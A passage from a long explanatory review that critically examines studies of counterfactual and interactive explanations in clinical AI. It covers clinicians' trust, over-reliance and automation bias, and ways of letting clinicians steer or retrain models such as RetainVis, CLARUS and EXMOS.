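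The same team followed this with a study of 41 practitioners, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2022). According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, participants found counterfactuals and similar patients easier to understand than the reasons for a single recommendation or the system's general logic. Brown and colleagues found the opposite, with attributions easiest to understand. The difference may be due to format, since the example counterfactual in the team's earlier study was one sentence about two facts, while Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals were sets of three to five line charts. If so, the amount a clinician has to read may matter more than the type of explanation.

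### Does control over the changes help?

The doctor who wanted to leave out contraceptives was asking for a control much like one tested in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026). The study took place in Karlsruhe with 64 students of technical subjects. Each student had 30 minutes to work out how five facts, labelled only A to E, affected a model's yes-or-no prediction. They could choose among ten data points and click a button to get ten counterfactuals for the one on the screen, as often as they liked.

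The groups differed in who controlled the algorithm that searched for counterfactuals. One group used fixed settings, and another got random settings with each click. The remaining students could use sliders to make the algorithm more or less likely to change a given fact, or to stop it from changing that fact at all.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
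| Exploration (data points chosen plus sets of counterfactuals) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Understanding, by test (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-rated (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but understood the model no better. They also found the work more demanding and frustrating. With only 21 or 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the scores make a gain of a whole point unlikely. The model was fairly easy to work out, though, and control might help more with a harder one.

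Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, but they scored about the same on the test as everyone else. The ratings of understanding in Brown and colleagues' study were also self-reported, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously.

The sliders gave students less control than an editing tool would. A student could stop the algorithm from changing B, but couldn't set B to 12 and see the new prediction. Kölmel and colleagues also used letters so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. That makes the test of understanding cleaner, but it means the main argument for letting physicians edit, that they know which changes are medically informative, doesn't apply here.

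All three groups could also generate as many counterfactuals as they wanted. Kölmel and colleagues arranged this because people with interactive tools in earlier experiments might have done better simply by seeing more information. In one of those 2019 experiments, Cheng and others (not the VBridge team) found that sliders improved people's tested understanding but took more time. Giving everyone the same access to information is a sensible way to isolate the effect of control. A hospital choosing a tool has less reason to separate control from information, because a physician edits a record to see predictions she hasn't seen yet.

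### Ranges that spare the user some edits

An algorithm can also do some of the exploring for the user. An ordinary counterfactual for a house price might read: "With a living area of 95 square metres, the predicted price would be €50,000 lower." An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres. A user who edits the inputs would have to try several values to learn as much.

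Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested both kinds with 236 people recruited online. Participants estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help and received either no explanation, importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

In the first 20 trials, people shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people shown no explanation. Importance scores (p = .163) and point counterfactuals (p = .079) did not significantly reduce errors. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior. Their results support showing intervals rather than no explanation, but are only weak evidence for choosing intervals over importance scores.

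Participants then saw 20 more houses without the model's prediction and tried to guess it. Those who had received explanations guessed no better than those who hadn't. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations teach people how a model behaves. Designers of editing tools hope that edits will teach people the same thing.

In the last 30 trials, each person chose whether to make the estimate or leave it to the AI. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. People tended to make larger errors when they made the estimate themselves, so choosing the AI was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether the interval group would also have relied on a bad model.

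### From students and house prices to clinicians

The extra effort that Kölmel and colleagues found probably applies to clinicians too, since a doctor on a ward has less time than a student in a laboratory. Practice might reduce that effort, as it did for some of CarePre's users. The lack of any gain in understanding is less likely to apply to clinicians, because the students had no relevant knowledge to use and most people who estimate house prices online aren't valuers.

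Expertise can also change how much a ready-made explanation helps. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and others gave 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists X-rays and diagnostic advice, with and without markings that explained the advice. The markings improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses (p = .042) but had no clear benefit for the radiologists (p = .12). These results are a reason to doubt that an explanation that helps laypeople will help specialists as much, though they don't prove that the two groups differ. Expertise may, by contrast, make editing more useful, because a specialist is more likely to know which changes are worth trying.

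## Whether counterfactuals help clinicians reject wrong predictions

Brown and colleagues' survey included no predictions that clinicians should have rejected. An experiment that does include them has to measure how often clinicians accept correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Otherwise, a display that made clinicians doubt every prediction would score very well.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether editing a patient's dated events helps clinicians reject wrong predictions. In the closest experiment, therapists read counterfactual explanations generated by an algorithm. The main result is encouraging, but the detailed counts are much less so.

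### Seven therapists and mostly wrong advice

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports an online experiment with seven therapists and ten students. The therapists averaged nearly 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and the students had none. Both groups watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They judged how much of the movement each patient could complete and whether the patient made up for weakness by using other joints, such as by leaning sideways.

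Participants recorded a first judgement and could change it after seeing a neural network's output. The network used joint positions from a motion-sensing camera, so there was no medical history to edit.

Each participant made eight decisions with each of two displays. Both displays included an attribution explanation, which listed the three highest-scoring measurements and compared the patient's affected side with the healthy one. The second display added counterfactual explanations in words. In one, the model's rating would change from full to limited movement if a shoulder measurement fell to 0.65 and an elbow measurement fell to 0.19. Participants could read these changes but couldn't try their own.

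Lee and Chew chose the cases so that, with each display, three of the model's outputs were right and five were wrong. They used one expert therapist's ratings as the correct answers.

With the counterfactuals, participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions out of 136, a drop of 21 percentage points. Therapists took 70 seconds per decision instead of 49, and students took 80 instead of 63. Average trust in the system was 45 out of 100 with the counterfactuals and 74 without them.

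Lee and Chew regard the lower trust as better calibrated, because only 37.5% of the outputs were right and 45 is closer to that than 74 is. This is weak evidence of calibration. The model was mostly wrong, so any change that made people more suspicious would have moved their ratings closer to its accuracy. If seven of the eight outputs had been right, 74 would have been closer. Participants were also rating how far they could trust the system's scores and analysis, not estimating how many of its outputs were right.

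### Where the 21% comes from

Lee and Chew present the 21% as a reduction in over-reliance, but it is a net figure. With the counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs, which is a large improvement. They also accepted 10 fewer right ones, and subtracting these leaves 29. Separating the therapists from the students changes the picture further:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
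|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

The students accounted for 24 of the 29. They had followed wrong outputs more readily than the therapists, so they had more room to improve, and the outputs they newly doubted were mainly wrong ones. The therapists' acceptance fell by almost the same proportion for right and wrong outputs, which looks like general doubt rather than a better ability to tell them apart.

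The therapists still came out slightly ahead, but only because the experiment contained more wrong outputs than right ones. Let $p$ be the share of a model's outputs that are right. If counterfactuals lower the acceptance of wrong outputs by $w$ and of right outputs by $r$, the gain in right decisions per output is

$$(1-p)\,w - p\,r.$$

The gain disappears when $p = w/(w+r)$. For the therapists, $w$ is 0.314 and $r$ is 0.286, so they break even with a model that is right about 52% of the time. With a more accurate model, they would make fewer right decisions with the counterfactuals than without them. For the students, the break-even point is about 81%.

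Lee and Chew's own model seems to be well above the therapists' break-even point. Tested on patients left out of its training data, it had an F1 score of 0.93 for completing the movement and 0.79 for the use of other joints. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. It isn't the share of outputs that are right, but a model that is right only half the time would rarely score so well.)

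Suppose a model is right about 85 patients in 100, and therapists react to it as they did in the experiment. With counterfactuals, they would accept about 5 fewer of the 15 wrong outputs, but also about 24 fewer of the 85 right ones. They would therefore make roughly 20 more mistakes than without counterfactuals. For students, the increase would be about 3. Therapists in practice might react differently, since a model that is usually right would give them less reason to doubt it. Even so, the headline result could mislead a clinic that uses a good model.

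### How little seven therapists can show

These break-even points are rough. A therapist who accepted all eight outputs with the first display and rejected all eight with the second would account for five fewer wrong outputs accepted and three fewer right ones. Two such people would account for ten and six, almost the same as the eleven and six that Lee and Chew counted for the whole group. If the therapists had rejected only three extra right outputs instead of six, their break-even point would have risen from 52% to 69%.

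The therapists' net gain of five decisions isn't statistically significant by the usual standard either (Lee and Chew report p < 0.1). So the experiment is too small to establish whether counterfactuals helped therapists tell right outputs from wrong ones or made them doubt both equally. People usually cite it as evidence that they helped.

The second display contained everything in the first plus some extra text, and participants spent longer on it. They may instead have rejected more outputs because they had more time to think, or because the text was confusing, as one therapist said it could be. Lee and Chew did not test a display with another kind of extra text, so these explanations remain possible.

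Seeing a wrong output lowered both groups' scores, even with the counterfactuals. Therapists' F1 scores on those cases fell by 2.8 points with counterfactuals and by 8.6 points with only the attributions. Students' scores fell by 14 points with counterfactuals and by 18 points with only the attributions.

### A sepsis display that clinicians could explore

Participants in Lee and Chew's experiment only read counterfactuals. A tool that responds to clinicians' own questions might work better, and Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero tested something closer to that in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (2026). In spring 2025, 17 clinicians (six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics, and four in other clinical jobs) used a system called SepsisVision to assess patients' risk of sepsis.

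Every participant used two interfaces. The explanatory one gave a fixed summary of which facts mattered most, with a written interpretation. The exploratory one offered "interactive, multi-modal model inquiries", which could mean changing a patient's values to see a new risk, but could equally mean asking for different charts or explanations of the same prediction. The experiment therefore tested exploring a prediction, but it is unclear whether that included editing the patient's record.

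Each clinician saw three patients with each interface. The system was right about two and wrong about the third, either raising a false alarm or missing the sepsis.

| Result | Explanatory | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after seeing the prediction | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Automation bias | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Appropriate scepticism about the wrong prediction | 65% | 47% |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 85.9 | 71.3 |

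The difference in accuracy is one decision out of 51. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16 percentage points worse to 18 percentage points better with the exploratory interface, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong, was about equally common with both interfaces.

Clinicians moved towards the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on the cases it got right and fell on the others. The largest fall, 40 percentage points, came when the exploratory interface showed a false alarm. Only some of the 17 clinicians saw a false alarm in that interface, so the figure comes from only a few people.

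The gap in scepticism came entirely from the less experienced clinicians. Among those with intensive care experience, 86% (six of seven) resisted the wrong prediction with either interface. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% (five of ten) with the fixed summary to 20% (two of ten) with the exploratory interface. Three people changing their behaviour is weak evidence, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not run significance tests on the comparisons by experience.

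Still, the pattern is consistent with a tool that relies on users to devise their own tests. Clinicians who know sepsis well can think of hard tests, while others may try easy ones and feel reassured. Average confidence with the exploratory interface rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after clinicians saw the prediction, without a matching gain in accuracy. Users of AICare in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* also became more confident but not measurably more accurate.

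The exploratory interface also took more time and mental effort. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend showing the simple summary first and letting clinicians open the interactive features when they want them. Several participants had suggested such a hybrid.

### Explanations that didn't expose a biased model

Small experiments can miss real benefits, so larger ones are also relevant, though these tested other kinds of explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 *JAMA* study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary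 disease was the cause.

Each clinician saw predictions from both a standard model and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any model, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations based on the X-ray. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost when they saw the biased model's predictions. Even that gain could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the upper end of that interval, clinicians would still have done noticeably worse than if they had seen no prediction.

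Jabbour thought the problem was that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A clinician who sees a highlighted part of an X-ray has to work out that a sound model wouldn't have used it. Editing a record requires a similar inference. When deleting amlodipine barely changed Mr Hale's predicted risk, his physician learned something only because she knew that a sound model's prediction would have changed more.

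*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a smaller but similar result from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with a model's predictions, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy was 88.5% when the display also highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced the model, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant.

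The same review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous study, according to the review, compared counterfactual images with two kinds of attribution in 118 people without medical expertise. Counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, satisfaction and trust. In Lee and Chew's experiment, however, they sharply lowered trust. The two results may not conflict, because the formats and models were different, but they are a reason not to assume that counterfactuals in general make people either more trusting or more critical.

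### Trust can rise while reliance stays the same

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna to imagine that intensive care beds were short. Each doctor read the charts of 59 critically ill patients and estimated their chances of survival. They then saw a computer's estimate, sometimes with an explanation, and estimated again.

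Laxar and colleagues measured reliance as weight on advice:

$$\frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{advice}}$$

A doctor who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and revises to 50% has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. Unlike a count of acceptances, this measure shows partial reliance.

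Both systems showed the same survival figures, though the doctors believed the systems were separate. One also showed a chart of factors that supposedly explained the prediction, but the researchers had generated the chart's values at random, and some of the factors were fictional. The median weight doctors gave to the system's figure was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In about 30% of cases the doctors didn't change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved it halfway to the system's figure.

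Months after the experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. The explanation was a meaningless chart, yet it apparently raised the doctors' trust without changing what they did. Memory may have contributed to the difference, since many people would expect to have trusted a system more if it came with explanations.

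Doctors who trusted the software more tended to follow it more. The correlation was 0.56, so differences in trust account for about 31% of the variation in reliance. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24%. Trust is therefore a rough guide to which doctors will follow a model, but the Vienna result shows that a designer can raise trust without affecting reliance. The Vienna study doesn't establish whether the doctors relied on the software appropriately, because Laxar and colleagues compared the doctors' estimates with the advice, not with the patients' outcomes.

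### Physicians who resisted wrong advice, and a lot of right advice

The most detailed evidence on experts and novices comes from an experiment on skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

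All participants saw a model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation in words from a large language model. The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each of them saw twelve images, and the model was right about ten.

Written explanations had the largest effect on the laypeople, whether the model was right or wrong. When it was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation added.

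The written explanations made laypeople more trusting of all predictions, right or wrong, whereas Lee and Chew's counterfactuals made therapists more doubtful of them all. In both cases, the effect on the average score depends on how often the model is right. An explanation that adds 4.8 points when the model is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong raises the average score if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues' model was right 83% of the time, so the laypeople did better overall, even though the explanations made them worse at noticing errors. Either kind of explanation can therefore produce a good average score without improving anyone's judgement of a particular prediction.

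The physicians had a much harder task. They saw clinical photographs that could show any of 34 skin conditions, half of them on darker skin, and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, regardless of which explanation accompanied the prediction. Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

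That account is plausible, but a less flattering one also fits the numbers. Before seeing the model's prediction, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the score. In Jabbour's experiment, where clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%, wrong predictions reduced it substantially.

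The physicians also failed to follow many of the model's correct predictions. With its help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and listed it among their three about 60% of the time. The model was right in about 79% of cases, so they would have done much better by copying its answer every time. Scepticism about a model is of little use if it applies equally to right and wrong predictions, as it probably did to some extent here and among Lee and Chew's therapists. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, working from a photograph without the patient's age or history is unlike ordinary practice. It may also have made the physicians reluctant to commit to a single answer.

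The comparison with medical students, who did the same task, somewhat supports the idea that experience protects people against wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the model was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But the label partly measures skill, because people who know more dermatology are more likely to get a case right when the model gets it wrong, however sceptical they are.

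Clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points in the group given the prediction alone and by 17.7 points in the group with written explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Zewe's news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, therefore overstates the comparison when it reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The written explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 when they had no help from the model. This could be useful even if their first answers are no better, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

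Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made a diagnosis before or after seeing the prediction. Average final accuracy was the same either way, but among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. Editing tools could encourage the same deference, because a physician sees the original risk before she can edit the record to get a new one. CarePre's users began with the prediction. Asking them to write down their own estimate first would take only a few seconds.

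### Counter-arguments for people who are too trusting

If counterfactuals make clinicians more doubtful in general, it would make sense to show them only to clinicians who aren't doubtful enough. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* with what they call counter-explanations, which are short statements of why the advice might be wrong. Unlike counterfactual explanations, these don't involve an altered record. For Mr Hale, one might read: "Heart failure is likely, but amlodipine could also have caused the swelling."

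In the medical part of the research, doctors recruited online each diagnosed 30 invented patients, choosing from four possible conditions. For each patient, they made a diagnosis, saw a simulated assistant's suggestion and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the doctors on their own (74%).

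Trust carried over from one patient to the next. Doctors mistakenly accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These figures cover cases in which the doctor had first chosen something else.)

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared three groups of 20 doctors. One group never saw counter-explanations, one always saw them, and one saw them only after reporting high trust. They ran the same comparison with laypeople answering school science questions. Showing counter-explanations only at high trust reduced over-reliance in those moments by 10 to 23%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20%. The total of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell by 19 to 36%. Unlike the therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment, participants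 became more critical of wrong advice without rejecting a matching amount of right advice.

Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the assistant overstated its confidence, laypeople who always saw counter-explanations did worse when their trust was high than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading a warning that always appears. Lee and Chew gave all participants, even those who already doubted the model, counterfactuals with every output, which may partly explain why participants did worse when the model was right.

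Counterfactuals may help partly by slowing people down. The therapists who read them took 21 seconds longer over each decision. In a separate test with the science questions, making trusting users wait ten seconds before their final choice also reduced over-reliance, even though they received no new information. A designer who wants physicians to reject more bad predictions should therefore compare an editing tool with a plain pause, which is far cheaper to build.

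It would be hard to copy this arrangement in a hospital. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a trust rating after every case because they couldn't infer trust accurately enough from how people used the assistant. Their doctors also found out immediately whether the assistant had been right. Mr Hale's physician would wait up to a year to learn whether he entered hospital with heart failure, so she would have much less evidence on which to base her trust. The simulated assistant also made its mistakes at random, while a real risk model tends to make the same mistake about similar patients, which its users could in principle learn to expect.

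The result suggests that editing tools should invite a physician to test a prediction only when she is about to accept it without question. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Whether accepting and rejecting is the right test

All these experiments judge a display by whether people agree with a model when they should. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on such measures. They group trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's own task under the acronym TRAP.

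They argue in part that clinicians seldom simply accept or refuse advice. They may follow half of a recommendation or adjust their own view slightly, as the Viennese doctors did when they moved partway toward the computer's answer. Predicting an outcome is also only one step in looking after a patient. Researchers might record that a wrong diagnosis misled a doctor in an experiment, when on a real ward she would have ordered a test that revealed the mistake. If Mr Hale's physician sends him for a heart scan because she can't decide between 31% and 18%, she has neither accepted nor rejected the prediction, and the scan may settle the question.

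Sivaraman and colleagues add that a laboratory experiment can give a model a role it would never have in practice. A clinician who considers every prediction in an experiment might ignore those predictions if they appeared after she had placed her orders. A tool can also be useful for something its designers didn't plan, such as explaining a decision to a colleague or a patient. In the researchers' own work, intensive care clinicians found a model's treatment recommendations largely out of line with what they expected, so the researchers turned to other possible roles for AI.

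This is a good argument against dismissing a tool because it failed to change a yes-or-no decision. It applies fairly well to editing. A physician who deletes furosemide from the record and sees the predicted risk fall may then write down why her colleague prescribed it, and this effect would be missed if we only counted accepted predictions.

This argument is less persuasive as a defence of the claim that editing helps physicians know when to overrule a model, because testing that claim means measuring reliance. Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon such measures altogether. They want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then recreate the clinician's real work as closely as possible, for instance by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words instead of approving a model's. A study of an editing tool would then give physicians whole charts, a realistic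 few minutes for each patient and the freedom to order further tests, with some wrong predictions among mostly right ones. Researchers could score what the physicians did for the patient as well as whether they agreed with the model.

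## Whether clinicians' edits can correct the model

If a clinician overrules the 31% for Mr Hale, the model will still make the same error for similar patients. Model steering is an attempt to correct the model itself. RetainVis has a control for this, and in several newer systems clinicians change the training data or mark what a model got wrong.

### How RetainVis retrains its model

The user marks events in one patient's record whose contribution scores should rise or fall. The tool adds up the scores that should rise, $s_{pos}$, and those that should fall, $s_{neg}$. It then adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss:

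$$L = e^{-s_{pos}+s_{neg}}$$

The loss shrinks as the marked scores move in the direction the user wants. Kwon and colleagues found that 10 to 20 small steps to reduce it worked best, and these take less than a second. The steps change only the embedding matrix used in RetainEX's final sum, so the attention weights stay fixed.

In the earlier worked example, furosemide's column in that matrix was (2.0, 1.0) and its contribution score was 1.2. Suppose the physician asks for a lower score and marks nothing else. The loss is $e^{1.2} = 3.32$. With the weights from that example, adding 1 to either number would add 0.4 to the score, so the slope of the loss is 3.32 × 0.4 = 1.33 for each number. Kwon and colleagues use a step size of 0.01, so the first step subtracts about 0.013 from both.

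| | Furosemide's column | Contribution score | Mr Hale's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2.000, 1.000) | 1.200 | 31.0% |
| After 1 step | (1.987, 0.987) | 1.189 | 30.8% |
| After 20 steps | (1.758, 0.758) | 1.006 | 27.0% |

Real columns have many more numbers (Kwon and colleagues tried sizes from 64 to 256), so 20 steps can move a score much further than this.

The loss measures only how far the scores have moved in the direction the user chose. Unlike the loss in ordinary training, it doesn't penalise predictions for differing from patients' outcomes. It never reaches a minimum, so the strength of the correction depends on when the tool stops minimising it.

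All patients share one column for furosemide. A woman who takes it for heart failure might have a visit with larger weights ($\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = (1.0, 0.5)). After the same 20 steps, her furosemide score would fall from 2.70 to 2.26, more than twice the fall in Mr Hale's. If her predicted risk was 62%, it would now be 52%, although nobody opened her record. The physician wanted furosemide to count for less only when amlodipine explains the swelling, but could not enter that condition through the control.

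### The patient whose risk rose from 7.6% to 60%

Kwon and colleagues demonstrate steering with their fictional analyst, who looks for patients with heart failure whom the model missed. She picks the one with the lowest prediction, .076. This patient's record includes high blood pressure and aspirin, but also serious injuries to the head, leg and body in May, followed by painkillers. The analyst suspects that the injuries caused the model's error.

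The analyst deletes the injuries and related drugs and moves the events near the end of June closer together. She then asks for higher contribution scores for high blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease, aspirin and bilirubin (measured in blood tests), and retrains the model. The prediction rises to .600.

The higher prediction doesn't show that the model improved, because the analyst already knew that the patient had developed heart failure, so anything that raised the prediction would have looked like a correction. The same changes would have made the prediction worse for a similar patient who stayed well. She could have separated the effect of retraining from that of her edits by running the retrained model on the original record, which is the one a doctor would have had, since the injuries really happened.

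In this example the analyst doesn't check any other patients. Kwon and colleagues report separately that they retested the model after they and medical experts had steered it using two patients it had misclassified, one with heart failure and one without. Both predictions improved, and the "mean diagnostic risk prediction scores" for the test data rose from 0.812 to 0.814. The researchers treat this as better overall performance, but it isn't clear what the scores measure. A rise in average predicted risk wouldn't in itself be an improvement, and a 0.002 gain in accuracy could easily be noise. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether RetainVis helps users solve problems.

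### Retraining on an altered patient

*CLARUS* (Metsch, Saranti and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that lets an expert retrain the whole model. The platform displays a patient as a network of genes and their interactions. A graph neural network, which takes such networks as input, classifies the patient, for example by type of cancer. The expert can add or delete genes and interactions, then either request a new prediction or retrain the model.

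Making a new prediction and retraining the model need different kinds of edit. An expert who deletes an interaction from a patient's network to see how much the prediction depends on it has created a patient who doesn't exist. That is fine for a new prediction, but retraining on the altered network would train the model on false data. Retraining makes sense only if the expert believes the original network was wrong.

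Metsch and colleagues present better understanding as an aim of CLARUS. Their abstract describes a working prototype, but reports neither a test with clinicians nor the model's accuracy before and after retraining. *Explainable AI Methods for Multi-Omics Analysis* (2024), a survey, nevertheless states that exploring changes in CLARUS enhances users' causal understanding and trust. Another review, *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024), describes the kidney cancer data in CLARUS as a demonstration of what the platform can do.

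### Health workers who changed the training data

Studies where clinicians adjust a model by changing its training data have had more participants. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 health workers 15 minutes to make a diabetes model as accurate as possible. All had experience of caring for people with diabetes, and 63 were under 30. The training data came from the records of 768 women, with eight facts about each. Participants could leave out a fact, exclude patients with values outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections for problems such as extreme values.

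The researchers randomly assigned participants to see explanations of the training data, of the model, or of both. Of those who saw both, 89% raised the model's accuracy above its original 80%, compared with 59% of those who saw only the data explanations and 40% of those who saw only the model explanations. The last two percentages fit the reported group sizes only if the paper has swapped them. The group that saw both achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, which is good evidence that the combination helped people raise this score.

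It is much weaker evidence that participants built better models. The score was the model's accuracy on its test data, and participants could see it after each attempt, try again and keep their best result. Suppose that no change made any real difference, and that each attempt independently had an even chance of raising the score. Someone making five attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one apparent improvement. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test the models on another group of patients, whose results nobody saw during the task.

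A follow-up by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared making manual changes with choosing automatic corrections. The 74 participants included doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training. Accuracy rose for 84% of those who made manual changes and 67% of those who used automatic corrections. Participants again had several tries at maximising accuracy, so the same doubt applies.

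Neither group's trust changed significantly, and participants who ended up with more accurate models didn't trust the system significantly more. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect clinicians to trust a model more just because they helped improve it, or treat their trust as evidence that they improved it.

### What clinicians know that the data don't show

Steering could help because clinicians know facts that are missing from the data or hard to learn from them. For example, the data don't include the reason for Mr Hale's furosemide, and the model could have learned about amlodipine's side effect but apparently didn't.

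Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested what clinicians' knowledge adds to a model that predicts whether patients will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. The model's predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer's stage got worse, with everything else unchanged. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and settled on nine factors that should only lower survival, including age, stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood. They then trained a second model in which those factors could only lower predicted survival.

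The models with and without the rules both had an AUC of 0.77 on 17,087 patients they hadn't trained on. The researchers also trained both models on smaller samples, 300 at each size, and the rules improved accuracy only with samples of 100 or 200 patients. With plenty of data, the clinicians' knowledge made the model's behaviour more sensible without making its predictions more or less accurate. None of the nine facts is a treatment, so the rules avoid the most serious problems with confounding by indication.

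Testing a model on data like its training data can miss some of the benefit of clinicians' input. For *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), researchers extracted 126 rules from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, and 15 clinicians judged how risky each rule's patients were without seeing the death rates. According to a summary by Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024), the clinicians' input didn't improve predictions on the original test set but did on a different sample of patients. This would be expected if the clinicians had spotted patterns peculiar to the original data, because a model that relies on such patterns does better on a test set that shares them.

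The clearest gain from clinicians' corrections comes from a study of X-rays. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed physicians which parts of each image had most influenced a model's prediction. The physicians outlined the correct areas on 100 images, chosen with a focus on pleural thickening, a rare finding that the model often got wrong. Retraining on those images and outlines raised the test AUC from 0.613 to 0.675. Retraining on the same images without the outlines left it at 0.613, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

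However, 84% of the images that the improved model flagged were still false alarms. The choice of images also mattered, because using 50 random ones with outlines gave an AUC of 0.610, slightly below the model's starting AUC. A physician who marks whatever cases she happens to see might therefore do little to improve the model.

Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, address models that do badly on groups with too few records. They found that involving experts in generating extra data could reduce this bias without making the model less accurate. Like the X-ray study, this approach gives the model new information to learn from, whereas RetainVis only changes how much weight the model gives the events it already has.

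### When the physician's fix is wrong

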